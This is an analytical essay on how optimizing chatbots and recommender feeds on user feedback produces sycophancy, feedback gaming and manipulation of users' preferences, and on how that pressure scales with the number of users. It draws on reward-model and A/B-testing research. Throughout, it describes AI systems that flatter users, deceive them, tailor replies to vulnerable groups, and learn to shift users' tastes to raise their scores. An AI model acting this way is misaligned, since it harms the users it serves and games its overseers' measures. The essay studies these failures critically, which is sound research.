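# Misalignment from optimizing on user feedback, and how it grows with the number of users

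## What user feedback is and how systems are trained on it

User feedback consists of the signals people give while using a product. Some of it is explicit, such as a thumbs up or a tap on "not interested". Much more is implicit, such as when a company records that someone watched a video to the end, replied to a post or came back the next day. Social media companies use these signals to rank their feeds, and some chatbot companies train their models on them or use them to help decide which model to release. Both kinds of system can learn to please users, mislead them or keep them using the product instead of serving them as intended. How much this tendency depends on the number of users is less settled.

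Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to put his savings into a café. By his own figures, the rent would exceed the revenue, so the plan is bad. The chatbot calls it bold and well thought out, and he presses thumbs up. The company now has a record of his question, the reply and his approval, but no record that the plan was bad, and it will not record the loss of his savings a year later. If the company trains on this record, the chatbot becomes slightly more likely to give similar replies to him and to people who write like him. One rating has almost no effect, but over a great many conversations, training picks up any consistent difference in approval between praise and criticism. A chatbot can therefore learn that praise earns approval without learning anything about cafés.

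Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating users at the expense of accuracy or of the users' interests. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider term, feedback gaming, for getting good feedback by means that do not serve the person giving it, such as flattery or deception. A chatbot that falsely claimed to have checked the man's figures against the local market would be gaming his feedback even if it never praised him.

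Misalignment here means that a system pursues the measured signal where it departs from what users would endorse on reflection. If the café plan had been good, the same praise and thumbs up would have involved no misalignment. Such departures are hard to detect because nobody records what people would think after reflecting. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues used people's stated values as a substitute. They asked 715 X users about their personal values, using a standard list of 19, and then scored the posts in two of each user's feeds: the posts from accounts the user followed, and the "For You" feed that X's algorithm fills. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts in line with them. Bernstein's explanation is that people engage with some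 posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and the platform treats both as a wish for more. Survey answers are an imperfect substitute for reflection, and some people may sincerely want to hear from opponents. Epstein concedes that a feed ranked by stated values could end up echoing the user's tastes.

### How a feed is ranked

The For You feed makes a good example because X publishes much of its code. Ranking begins with a pool of candidates. According to X, these come partly from accounts the user follows and partly from a search across the whole platform. A model then predicts, for each candidate, how likely this particular user is to take each of a number of actions. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists 15 of them in the code of January 2026, among them liking, replying, clicking, watching a video, lingering over the post, blocking its author and reporting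 it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(report) × P(report) + …

The weights express what the company counts as success. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, gives the values from X's August 2026 release: 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, about 5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* adds the negative ones, which run from −31 for a block and −43 for "not interested" to −234 for a report. (The two accounts disagree about a follow, which Hutchinson puts at 4 and Business Today at 8.)

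An example with invented probabilities shows how these weights affect ranking. If a reader has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph, a 1 per cent chance of replying to it and a 0.1 per cent chance of copying its link, the photograph scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12. An infuriating political post may have only a 2 per cent chance of a like, but an 8 per cent chance of a reply and a 0.5 per cent chance of a copied link. It scores 0.01 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.51 and ranks above the photograph. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that the reader taps "not interested" on the political post, its score falls by 0.43 to 0.08, below the photograph. The "not interested" button can therefore push such posts down, but only for readers who use it, and a reader who stays to argue gives the opposite signal.

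Companies use user signals at two points in this process. They train the prediction model on what users did before, and they can test a new model or a new set of weights on some users before giving it to all of them. The choice of signals to predict also matters. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* discussed the code that Twitter released in 2023. It welcomed the apparent absence of implicit signals such as pausing over a tweet, arguing that people cannot help staring at some things they would never choose to pass on. X did not update that code, as Social Media Today noted, until it published the new version in January 2026. The new list of actions includes lingering time, although how much a prediction affects the ranking depends on its weight.

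### How a chatbot is tuned

A chatbot composes its replies instead of sorting existing posts, so a company has to shape its behaviour in advance, in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an update that April that had made GPT‑4o flatter users, describes the later stages for ChatGPT. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes its own answers, which are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

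The scores usually come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict what people would rate highly. In the standard method a person looks at two answers, A and B, to the same question and picks the better. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

turns the gap between the numbers into a probability. Equal numbers mean an even chance, and a gap of 2 means that A wins about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the numbers until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible.

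Users rarely see two answers side by side, so their feedback calls for a simpler model that predicts whether a reply will get a particular reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built one at Meta from the heart emoji that users of its assistant can attach to a reply. During reinforcement learning, they gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and compared weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for predicted hearts. A penalty, common in this kind of training, kept the model being trained from drifting too far from its starting point. Han and colleagues call the hearts "implicit" feedback, though a user has to press and hold a message to leave one. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used signals that are implicit in the ordinary sense. One of its labels marked a chatbot's reply as good if the person's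 next message sounded joyful and had at least five words. The paper calls such signals a "coarse proxy" for quality.

Before releasing a new version, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives randomly chosen users one of two versions and compares their behaviour. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the AI characters that Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These tests measured the breadth and depth of engagement, which generally means how much and how often people use a product. Breadth is the share of days in the test on which the average user engaged at all. Depth is the average total engagement among users who engaged at least once. Depth can rise because light users have left, which is a reason to read the two figures together.

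| Stage | What the company does | How users' behaviour can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Trains a model to predict text | Normally not as ratings |
| Fine-tuning | Trains it on good answers | Users' messages supply the questions; predicted reactions help pick the answers |
| Reward model | Trains a second model to predict ratings | Thumbs, hearts and continued chats supply the ratings |
| Reinforcement learning | Makes high-scoring replies more likely | The reward model supplies scores; recent chats supply the questions |
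| A/B test | Compares versions on randomly chosen users | Reactions and usage help decide which version ships |

Not everything in the last column is feedback, because a company can train a model on its users' questions without using their approval. Nie and colleagues drew training questions from recent conversations, so users influenced which situations the model was trained on, but a reward model scored the replies.

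### Users and paid annotators

Annotator feedback comes from people whom a company pays to rate a system's outputs, usually under written guidelines. It costs money and arrives slowly. User feedback, as Williams and colleagues point out, costs the company nothing and keeps coming for as long as people use the product. But it is sparse. Only about 0.1 per cent of the messages in Han and colleagues' data received a heart, and they trained their reward model on a million examples, a tenth of which had one. If each of those hearts came from a different message, collecting them took roughly 100 million messages, which only a very widely used product generates.

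Users also have a personal stake in the answer that annotators lack. The man with the café wants his plan to be good, while an annotator reading the same exchange loses nothing by hearing that it is not. But a user often knows things that an annotator must guess, such as whether the advice fixed the leaking tap. Han and colleagues defend user feedback on roughly this ground, arguing that annotators who follow guidelines express the researchers' priorities rather than those of the people the product is for. This argument is good when users can check the answer soon after they get it. It is much weaker in the café example, where the man gives a thumbs up a year before he sees the result.

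The model also has information about the user who rates its reply, from the current conversation and perhaps from earlier ones, so it can tailor the reply to that user's particular hopes. Williams and colleagues observe that it generally has no information about an annotator, and can therefore exploit only weaknesses that annotators share on average. They note an exception for annotators who chat with the model themselves, as some of Meta's did for *CharacterFlywheel*.

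Using annotators doesn't fully solve these problems, because they can also miss errors and they rate whatever the company asks them to rate. Nie and colleagues took their main reward from trained, paid annotators because they found user signals noisy. For instance, people tended to press thumbs up at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes cluster, so a model trained to predict thumbs up would come to favour pleasantries. But they asked the annotators to rank replies by how engaging they were, so the aim was still engagement.

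### Training, selection and commercial interest

A company may train a model on user signals, use those signals to choose between finished models, or want people to use its product more. Each of these can occur without the others, but public argument often treats them as one thing.

Training can change a model's behaviour the most. Han and colleagues ran roughly 10,000 training steps with 128 examples in each, and so many small corrections can build up a habit that no earlier version had. An A/B test can only choose among a few existing versions, but it can select for effects that training on single replies tends to miss. Han and colleagues warn that it is hard to predict from one message whether a user will still be around weeks later, whereas a week-long test counts the users who return. A version that people find hard to stop using can win such a test even if no user rating went into its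 training. *CharacterFlywheel* comes close to this case. Nie and colleagues judged their models of user signals too easy to exploit for direct reinforcement learning and used them only to help pick fine-tuning examples, but they tested every model update on live engagement.

Across ten versions of Meta's assistant, the average score from Han and colleagues' heart model correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. They therefore proposed using the score to decide which versions to release, as well as using it as a training reward. Because the score mainly captures a positive tone, they proposed pairing it with separate checks of safety and factual accuracy.

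A company's desire for more use affects a model only when someone acts on it, by picking a training signal, writing guidelines for annotators or choosing which version to release. Williams and colleagues are right that optimizing for satisfaction or engagement suits a company's interests. This makes such decisions more likely, but it doesn't show that any particular company has made them. A commercial motive isn't necessary either, since a charity with nothing to sell could produce the same flattery by training its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings.

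### Risk from adoption and risk from capability

Adoption-proportional risk rises with how many people use a system and how much they rely on it. For example, if a flattering chatbot's bad advice about cafés leads one user in 100,000 into a ruinous investment each year, a million users will mean ten ruined people and a hundred million users a thousand. Capability-threshold risk appears once a system is capable enough, however few people use it. A model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon would be dangerous even with a single user, if that user intended harm. The order of steps in OpenAI's release process reflects this difference. The company checks potentially frontier models for dangerous capabilities, including those related to cyberattacks and biological weapons, before it lets a small group of users try the new version in an A/B test.

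For the adoption-proportional kind, the expected harm is roughly

harm = N × p × h

where N is the number of users, p the chance that the system harms any one of them in a year, and h the size of the harm. With p fixed, harm keeps pace with N and no more. The worry about user feedback is that p may itself climb with N, because each new user adds data to train on and a commercial reason to carry on. It could also fall, if a larger company spends more on testing and hears about its failures sooner. And h may not stay the size of one man's savings, if enough people come to rely on the same few systems. The central question is whether harm that grows in this way could ever become catastrophic, in the sense of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over the main institutions of society, or whether catastrophe would have to come from capability. The answer determines how much protection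 slow adoption could give, since keeping N small does nothing by itself about a system that is dangerous with one user.

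## Why more users can mean stronger optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes a system towards a higher score on the measure being optimized. If this pressure rises with the number of users, a chatbot that seldom flatters people when it has few users may flatter them more often once it has many. The pressure could rise because a company with more users can run more accurate tests, collect more ratings, and earn more from any given improvement in engagement. But these advantages grow at very different rates, and some may not necessarily increase the pressure at all.

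### Finer tests

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot brings more people back the following week. In an A/B test, it gives each version to a group of n users and compares the shares who return. Even two identical versions would differ a little by chance, so a small difference means nothing unless n is large. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives a common rule of thumb: each group needs about 16σ²/δ² users, where δ is the smallest difference the test can reliably detect and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much users vary. Such a test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real difference of size δ. For a rate p, such as the share of users who return, σ² is p(1 − p), and the rule becomes

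δ ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

If half the users return, the smallest detectable difference in return rate between two groups is about 2 percentage points with 10,000 users in each group, and about 0.06 points with 10 million.

Suppose a slightly more flattering version raises the share of users who return from 50 to 50.1 per cent. A company that tests it on 10,000 users per group, and releases whichever version did better, will choose the flattering one only about 56 per cent of the time. With 10 million users per group, it will choose the flattering one almost every time. Larger tests make the company better at increasing whatever it measures, so they would also help it choose a slightly more accurate version if accuracy brought people back.

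Precision grows more slowly than the number of users, however. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) notes that the number of users a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes four times as many users. Going from 10,000 users to 10 million, a 1,000-fold increase, makes the test only about 32 times as precise.

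A growing company may also prefer to run more tests instead of larger ones. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) treats a company's users as a limited pool, where each user can be in only one test at a time. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) summarizes earlier work showing that, if a few ideas are far better than the rest, the best strategy is to try many ideas on fewer users each. A company could split its 10 million users per group into a hundred tests with 100,000 per group. Each test would detect differences of about 0.6 points, so it would usually miss the flattering version above, but the company would have a hundred chances to find a larger effect. The number of tests can therefore grow in proportion to the number of users, as long as the company has enough ideas to test. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version of Meta's AI characters 10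 per cent of the traffic, as a compromise between speed, risk and accuracy. Some of their tests before the public launch were too small to rule out an effect of zero.

Having more users in a test helps most when a company wants to detect effects on rare groups. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 per cent of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A test comparing two sets of 10,000 users would include about 7 such people in each set, and a test comparing two sets of 10 million would include about 7,000. The company could reliably detect a change in the share of these people who return only if it was at least about 75 percentage points in the smaller test, or about 2.4 points in the larger one.

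But the company has to look at the group separately. Suppose that half of these people would return under the old version and all of them would return under the new one, because it encourages their delusions. The return rate for all users would rise by only 0.035 points, which would probably be too small to detect even in the larger test. The company could find the harm in its data only if it had some way of recognizing these conversations and a reason to check them. A model trained on the same data can learn to treat these people differently without anyone having defined the group, if they write in a recognizable way and approve of different replies. Chatbots did this with a 2 per cent minority of simulated users in experiments described later.

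### Random errors and shared bias

More users also provide more ratings. This reduces random error, but it does nothing about a leaning that most of the raters share.

Suppose a company is choosing between an honest and a flattering reply to people like the man who wants to put his savings into a café. The honest reply is worth 1.0 on some scale of quality and the flattering one 0.6, but users overrate flattery by 0.6, so on average they rate the flattering reply 1.2 and the honest one 1.0. Individual ratings vary widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 2. The company collects the same number of ratings for each reply and prefers the one with the higher average. The table gives the chance that it prefers the flattering reply, both in this case and if users overrated flattery by only 0.3.

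| Ratings per reply | Flattery overrated by 0.6 | Flattery overrated by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 46% |
| 100 | 76% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 13% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With few ratings, the company is close to guessing. With many, it follows the average opinion of its users almost perfectly. This is good if their bias is smaller than the real difference in quality, but if the bias is larger, more data can turn an occasional mistake into a consistent one.

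Nie and colleagues found that random disagreement largely averages out in practice. They had three annotators judge each pair of replies. One reward model learned only from the pairs on which all three agreed, and another learned from one randomly chosen judgment per pair. When tested on unanimous pairs, the first was right 70.9 per cent of the time and the second 71.0 per cent, compared with 66.8 per cent for a model without this training, so the noisier labels did not reduce accuracy on this test. But a test against unanimous judgments can't reveal a mistake that all three annotators make.

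### What more data does to overoptimization

Much of the research on errors in reward models concerns the kind that more data can reduce. These errors lead to overoptimization, in which a developer optimizes a measure so far that it keeps rising while what it was meant to track gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models and measured how the gold score changed.

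They did this both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The gold scores followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The distance d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the rise slows and reverses as the distance grows. Gao and colleagues estimated α and β from their results, separately for each method.

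For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve rises to 1.25 at a distance of 2.5 and falls back to zero at a distance of 5. The small reward model's score can keep rising throughout, so a developer who looked only at that score would see no reason to stop. If a better reward model halves β to 0.1, the peak doubles to 2.5 and comes at a distance of 5, so the developer can optimize harder before the results get worse.

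When Gao and colleagues kept the size of the reward model fixed and trained it on more comparisons, gold scores improved and overoptimization fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The coefficients α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model.

This would suggest that a company with more users is safer at any given level of optimization, but the same gold model both provided the labels and judged the result. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment therefore leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. An excessive liking for flattery creates such a gap. To include it, they would have needed a gold model that overrated flattery and a separate, unbiased judge. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that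 the curves may not hold for more capable models.

Later research found the same problem in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge.

A reward model is least reliable on kinds of answers it has not seen, so adding fresh ratings helps more than relying on old ones alone. A company with many users can quickly collect ratings of its newest model and train again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this cycle four times with simulated ratings. Overoptimization tended to decrease with each round, and pooling the data from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. The gains shrank after three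 rounds for most methods, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how fast the benefit of data grows. They found that the best attainable gain is roughly proportional to

√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, which is d² in the notation above. Whichever of the two terms is smaller limits the result. They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people. For their smallest reward model, √log M accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best score and growth in direct proportion to M for only 57 per cent, although plain log M did almost as well at 99.0 per cent. The pattern also survived random noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

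This growth is very slow, since going from a million comparisons to a billion raises √log M by only about a fifth. But the formula also implies that a developer should let K rise with log M, because a smaller K wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimization. A company that did this would optimize harder as its user base grew. Its users would benefit if the ratings contained only random errors, but if they shared a liking for flattery, the company would also be optimizing harder for flattery.

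Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed this second case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They assumed unlimited ratings, which leave no random error, and studied the effect of stronger optimization. In the standard theory of this kind of training, each answer's original chance is multiplied by e^(s × r), where r is the answer's reward and s is the strength of optimization, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. In the café example with the larger bias, the flattering reply has a reward 0.2 higher than the honest one. If both were equally likely at first, the flattering reply's chance rises to 55 per cent at s = 1 and 88 per cent at s = 10. With the smaller bias, its reward is 0.1 lower than the honest reply's, and its chance falls to 27 per cent at s = 10. Stronger optimization can therefore make a chatbot more or less sycophantic, depending on which reply the ratings favour.

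Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour agreement with users, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored the replies with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Stronger optimization, in the form of selecting the highest-scoring reply from a larger set, increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. The model's starting behaviour also matters, because training has little to amplify if the model almost never agrees with a false claim.

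They also conjecture that sycophancy will be greater when the person who asks a question also rates the answer, since someone who has a misconception is likely to prefer a reply that repeats it. Users normally rate answers to their own questions. They did not test the conjecture, but if it is right, a company that replaces a few thousand annotators' ratings with millions of users' ratings would get a training signal that is less noisy but more biased toward sycophantic answers.

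### Selection through release decisions

A long series of A/B tests can shape a model, even though the tests don't train it. One critic compares the process to evolution. Each version of a chatbot differs from the last in many ways, some of them unintended, because even one changed line in its instructions can affect every reply. The company releases the new version to everyone only if measures such as retention hold up, and then builds the next version on top of it. Traits that bring users back therefore tend to survive, whether or not anyone planned them. Helpfulness is one such trait, but others might be agreeing with users, suggesting another question when the user already has an answer, or seldom admitting ignorance, since an admission might lead the user to try a rival product.

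The critic concedes that this selection is weak. Each decision about whether to release a version carries about one bit of information, so fifty decisions provide at most 50 bits, while a training run can use hundreds of thousands of ratings. The critic did not expect A/B tests to have played a major part in shaping chatbots by late 2025.

Suppose a company has 50 possible changes, each as likely to lower the weekly return rate as to raise it, and their effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. If the company released every change untested, the rate would on average stay the same. If it tests them and releases only those that appear to help, and their effects add up, the rate will rise by about 0.3 points with 10,000 users per group and about 2 points with 10 million. With a billion users per group, the rise would still be about 2 points, because 10 million are enough to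 decide nearly every case correctly. To raise the rate further, the company would have to test more changes or bolder ones.

The comparison with evolution is imperfect because developers don't make changes at random. They propose changes they expect to work, so a test selects among options people have already chosen, and people can still reject the version that wins. But the number of tests may well be rising. In September 2025, OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, and put Statsig's founder in charge of engineering for OpenAI's applications.

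### Revenue and competition

The financial reward for engagement grows in proportion to the number of users, much faster than the accuracy of a test does. Suppose a company earns $10 a year from each user, and a change to its chatbot would stop one user in a thousand from leaving. With 100,000 users, the change is worth $1,000 a year. With 100 million, it is worth $1 million. If the change costs $50,000 to develop and test, it pays for itself within a year only if the company has more than 5 million users. A small company would have no good reason to look for such a change, even if it could detect the effect.

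The kind of engagement that brings in revenue depends on how a company charges. A company that sells advertising gains from each additional hour of use. One that charges a flat monthly fee gains when people renew, but long conversations add to its computing costs. A large company also loses more from mistakes, since a fault that drives away one user in a thousand would cost it the same $1 million. This should encourage it to avoid harming people, but only to the extent that the harm reduces its profits, and a user losing their savings a year later might not reduce them.

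Competition can add to the pressure in a similar way. If a company has 100 million users and a rival's flattering chatbot attracts 1 per cent of them, the company loses a million users, and its managers may decide they have to respond. But competitive pressure depends more on how easily people can switch than on how many users a company has. A dominant company whose users rarely leave can turn down a profitable but harmful change more easily than a small company fighting for survival. Competition also rewards honesty where users can recognize it. For example, a programmer soon finds out whether a chatbot's code works, and can switch to another chatbot if it doesn't.

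### What does not grow by itself

The developer decides how hard to train through settings such as the number of training steps, the weight given to user signals and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A larger user base does not by itself change these settings. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping training early. For its AI characters, Meta also set a limit on how strongly its reward models should prefer a new version to the old one.

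Developers also don't use everything their users produce. Nie and colleagues had more conversations than they could train on, so they filtered them for safety and privacy, removed near-duplicate messages and capped each character at 3 per cent of the sample. For a company in this position, doubling the traffic provides more data to choose from but doesn't necessarily enlarge the training set.

Additional data also becomes less useful as it accumulates, and a company can gather a large amount well before it has hundreds of millions of users. A product with a million users who each receive ten messages a day would need about ten days to collect as many hearts as Han and colleagues used for their reward model, if its users gave them as often as users of Meta's assistant. Later data may matter mainly because conversations change. When Nie and colleagues added three newer batches of annotators'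 preferences to a reward model's training data, its accuracy rose only from 72.5 to 74.2 per cent on the oldest batch, but from 57.5 to 74.2 per cent on the newest.

A small company that trains its chatbot aggressively on thumbs-up ratings can put it under more pressure to flatter than a company a hundred times its size that uses such ratings only as a check.

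## When feedback rewards changing the user

What people watch and read can change what they want next, so a system that serves the same person repeatedly can raise its score either by finding what the person already likes or by making the person easier to please. The calculations so far have left out the second possibility because they treated users' tastes as fixed. A system has an influence incentive if changing what users want, believe or do would raise its score.

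### A two-day example

Suppose a feed shows a man one video a day for two days and is scored by how many minutes he watches. He likes gardening and will watch a gardening video for 5 minutes. He will watch a political rant for 3 minutes, but it will leave him angry and curious. After that, he would watch another rant for 9 minutes the next day, but a gardening video for only 2.

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Total minutes |
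|---|---|---|
| Gardening (5) | Gardening (5) | 10 |
| Gardening (5) | Rant (3) | 8 |
| Rant (3) | Gardening (2) | 5 |
| Rant (3) | Rant (9) | 12 |

If the company trains the feed to maximize the two-day total, the best policy is to show two rants. If it trains the feed to maximize each day's minutes separately, the best choice on day 1 is gardening, because a rant would get 3 minutes instead of 5, and the extra minutes it leads to on day 2 don't count towards day 1's score. His taste then stays the same, so gardening is also best on day 2.

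Researchers call the number of rounds that count towards the score the horizon. With a horizon of H days, changing the man's taste pays if

c < g × (H − 1)

where c is what the feed loses on the first day and g is what it gains on each later day. Here c is 2 and g is 4, so two days are enough. If g were only half a minute, the change would take six days to pay off. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a more general version for simple cases in which a person's preferences can change only once and cannot change back. If the long-run average score is higher after the change than it could be without it, then a long enough horizon makes changing the person the best policy.

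### What simulated recommenders learned

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested whether a learning algorithm would find such a policy. Their simulated feed recommended 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned one point per click. A "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking any other. Each post from the opposing side made users more likely, on average, to click posts from their own side later, up to a limit of 75 per cent. If, for illustration, eight right-wing posts were enough to reach this limit, a feed that showed those first and left-wing posts afterwards could expect 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks, compared with 30 × 0.4 = 12 from left-wing posts alone.

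The algorithm, a standard one that learns from long-run rewards by trial and error, found this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the users' leanings. It then showed mainly right-wing posts, though few users clicked them, and spent the second half on left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whose tastes it could not shift, it mostly recommended what they already liked. It also used the strategy on kinds of users that were not in its training.

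However, a much cruder recommender earned a similar number of clicks by choosing sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly arrived at the manipulative policy even though a safer one did about as well. But it also means that, in this simulation, a company could have ruled out manipulation without losing many clicks.

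Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a recommender trained on long-run engagement with one trained on each recommendation separately. In their simulation, people with certain tastes made more predictable choices, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. People's tastes also drifted towards the content they expected to see. The long-run system scored 7.49 and the other scored 5.71. The long-run system also pushed users far from their original tastes and concentrated their tastes in one small region.

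To measure the effect, Carroll and colleagues rescored the same choices using the tastes users had started with. The long-horizon system scored −0.08 and the single-step system scored 1.99. The long-horizon system had therefore increased engagement with content that would have been worth nothing to these users at the start.

The single-step system also shifted tastes, though less. It didn't have to give up any immediate reward to do so, because the recommendation with the highest immediate reward may also change the person. In the two-day example, this would happen if rants held the man's attention for 6 minutes from the start.

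In both simulations, the researchers wrote the rules for how users change. The results show that an algorithm can discover and use such rules, but measuring how much real people change requires experiments on real feeds.

### Why a short horizon is not enough

The simplest remedy is to score a system on one round at a time. This reduces performance because the system can no longer plan over several rounds, even for something useful like teaching a difficult subject. It can also make some harms worse. Clickbait gets clicks right away but makes people trust the feed less later, so scoring one round at a time rewards showing it, while scoring over a longer horizon may not. According to the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

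A chatbot can influence a person within a single round, because people rate a reply after reading it. In the café example, a reply could talk the man out of his doubts about the rent, and he could then give it a thumbs up because he no longer has them. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary training on human ratings can reward this kind of persuasion, including flattery and hiding information. Later experiments used simulated users to test language models for this behaviour.

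A company can also lengthen the horizon without meaning to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how this happens in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. For instance, a feed can predict clicks more accurately if it changes its readers' interests or drives away the readers it predicts badly. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the training method keeps the algorithm from learning to act on it. They worried that a change in the method could let the algorithm learn to do so, even if the measure of success stayed the same.

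Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner loses half a point now by cooperating but gains one point in the next round. A learner trained only on the current round should never cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. With large populations and frequent selection, the learners often cooperated, although each was still trained only on the current round.

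Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons for the cooperation. The first is that selection can reward results over a longer period than the training does. The second is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation tends to coincide with high scores. The second effect can occur without any outer loop. Under specially chosen starting conditions, another single-round method learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs.

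They also simulated a news service with 20 recommenders, each trained to predict individual clicks. Showing an article increased readers' interest in similar articles, and readers who liked the top article used the service more. When an outer loop regularly copied the most accurate recommenders, accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. At the same level of accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop caused more change than those without it if they were more than 60 per cent accurate, and less if they were below 60 per cent.

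A company has a similar outer loop if it trains its feed on single reactions but repeatedly retrains it and keeps whichever model has the best monthly retention. Its A/B tests usually keep each user on one version, so if a version changes people's tastes in the first week, its own retention benefits in the fourth. The effect is probably weaker than in the game because a company compares far fewer versions than the 1,000 learners in the game's largest populations.

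Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. This mostly stopped cooperation in the game but made no clear difference in the news simulation. A company could similarly reassign users to a different version each day. No version would then benefit much from having changed its own users, but the company would also lose its best way of noticing slow harms, such as declining trust.

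### Whose preferences count

Any other remedy has to distinguish good influence from bad, and the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues shows why this is hard. In one of its examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. He would score a recommendation of one at −100, and he scores being left alone at 10. But a single recommendation would turn him into a believer, who would score further recommendations at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over two rounds, leaving him alone earns 20 points and converting him earns 0, but over three rounds the totals are 30 and 100. Bob would end up satisfied with a change that would have horrified him beforehand.

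In another example, Diana is tired and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has started, she is glad of the nudges. Carroll and colleagues gave her the same scores as Bob. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and encourage Diana, but no rule based only on the scores can do both.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might choose:

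| What the system maximizes | Does it influence Bob and Diana? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment | Yes, over three or more rounds | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction judged by final preferences | Yes, even in one round | Ignores what people wanted beforehand |
| Satisfaction judged by initial preferences | No | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
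| Satisfaction judged by the preferences people would have had without the system | No | Gives no credit for helping people improve on those preferences |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with no influence on preferences | No | Often permits only inaction |
| Satisfaction in the current round | No | Allows clickbait and prevents planning |
| Satisfaction judged by one chosen set of preferences | Depends on the choice | Someone has to decide which preferences are right |
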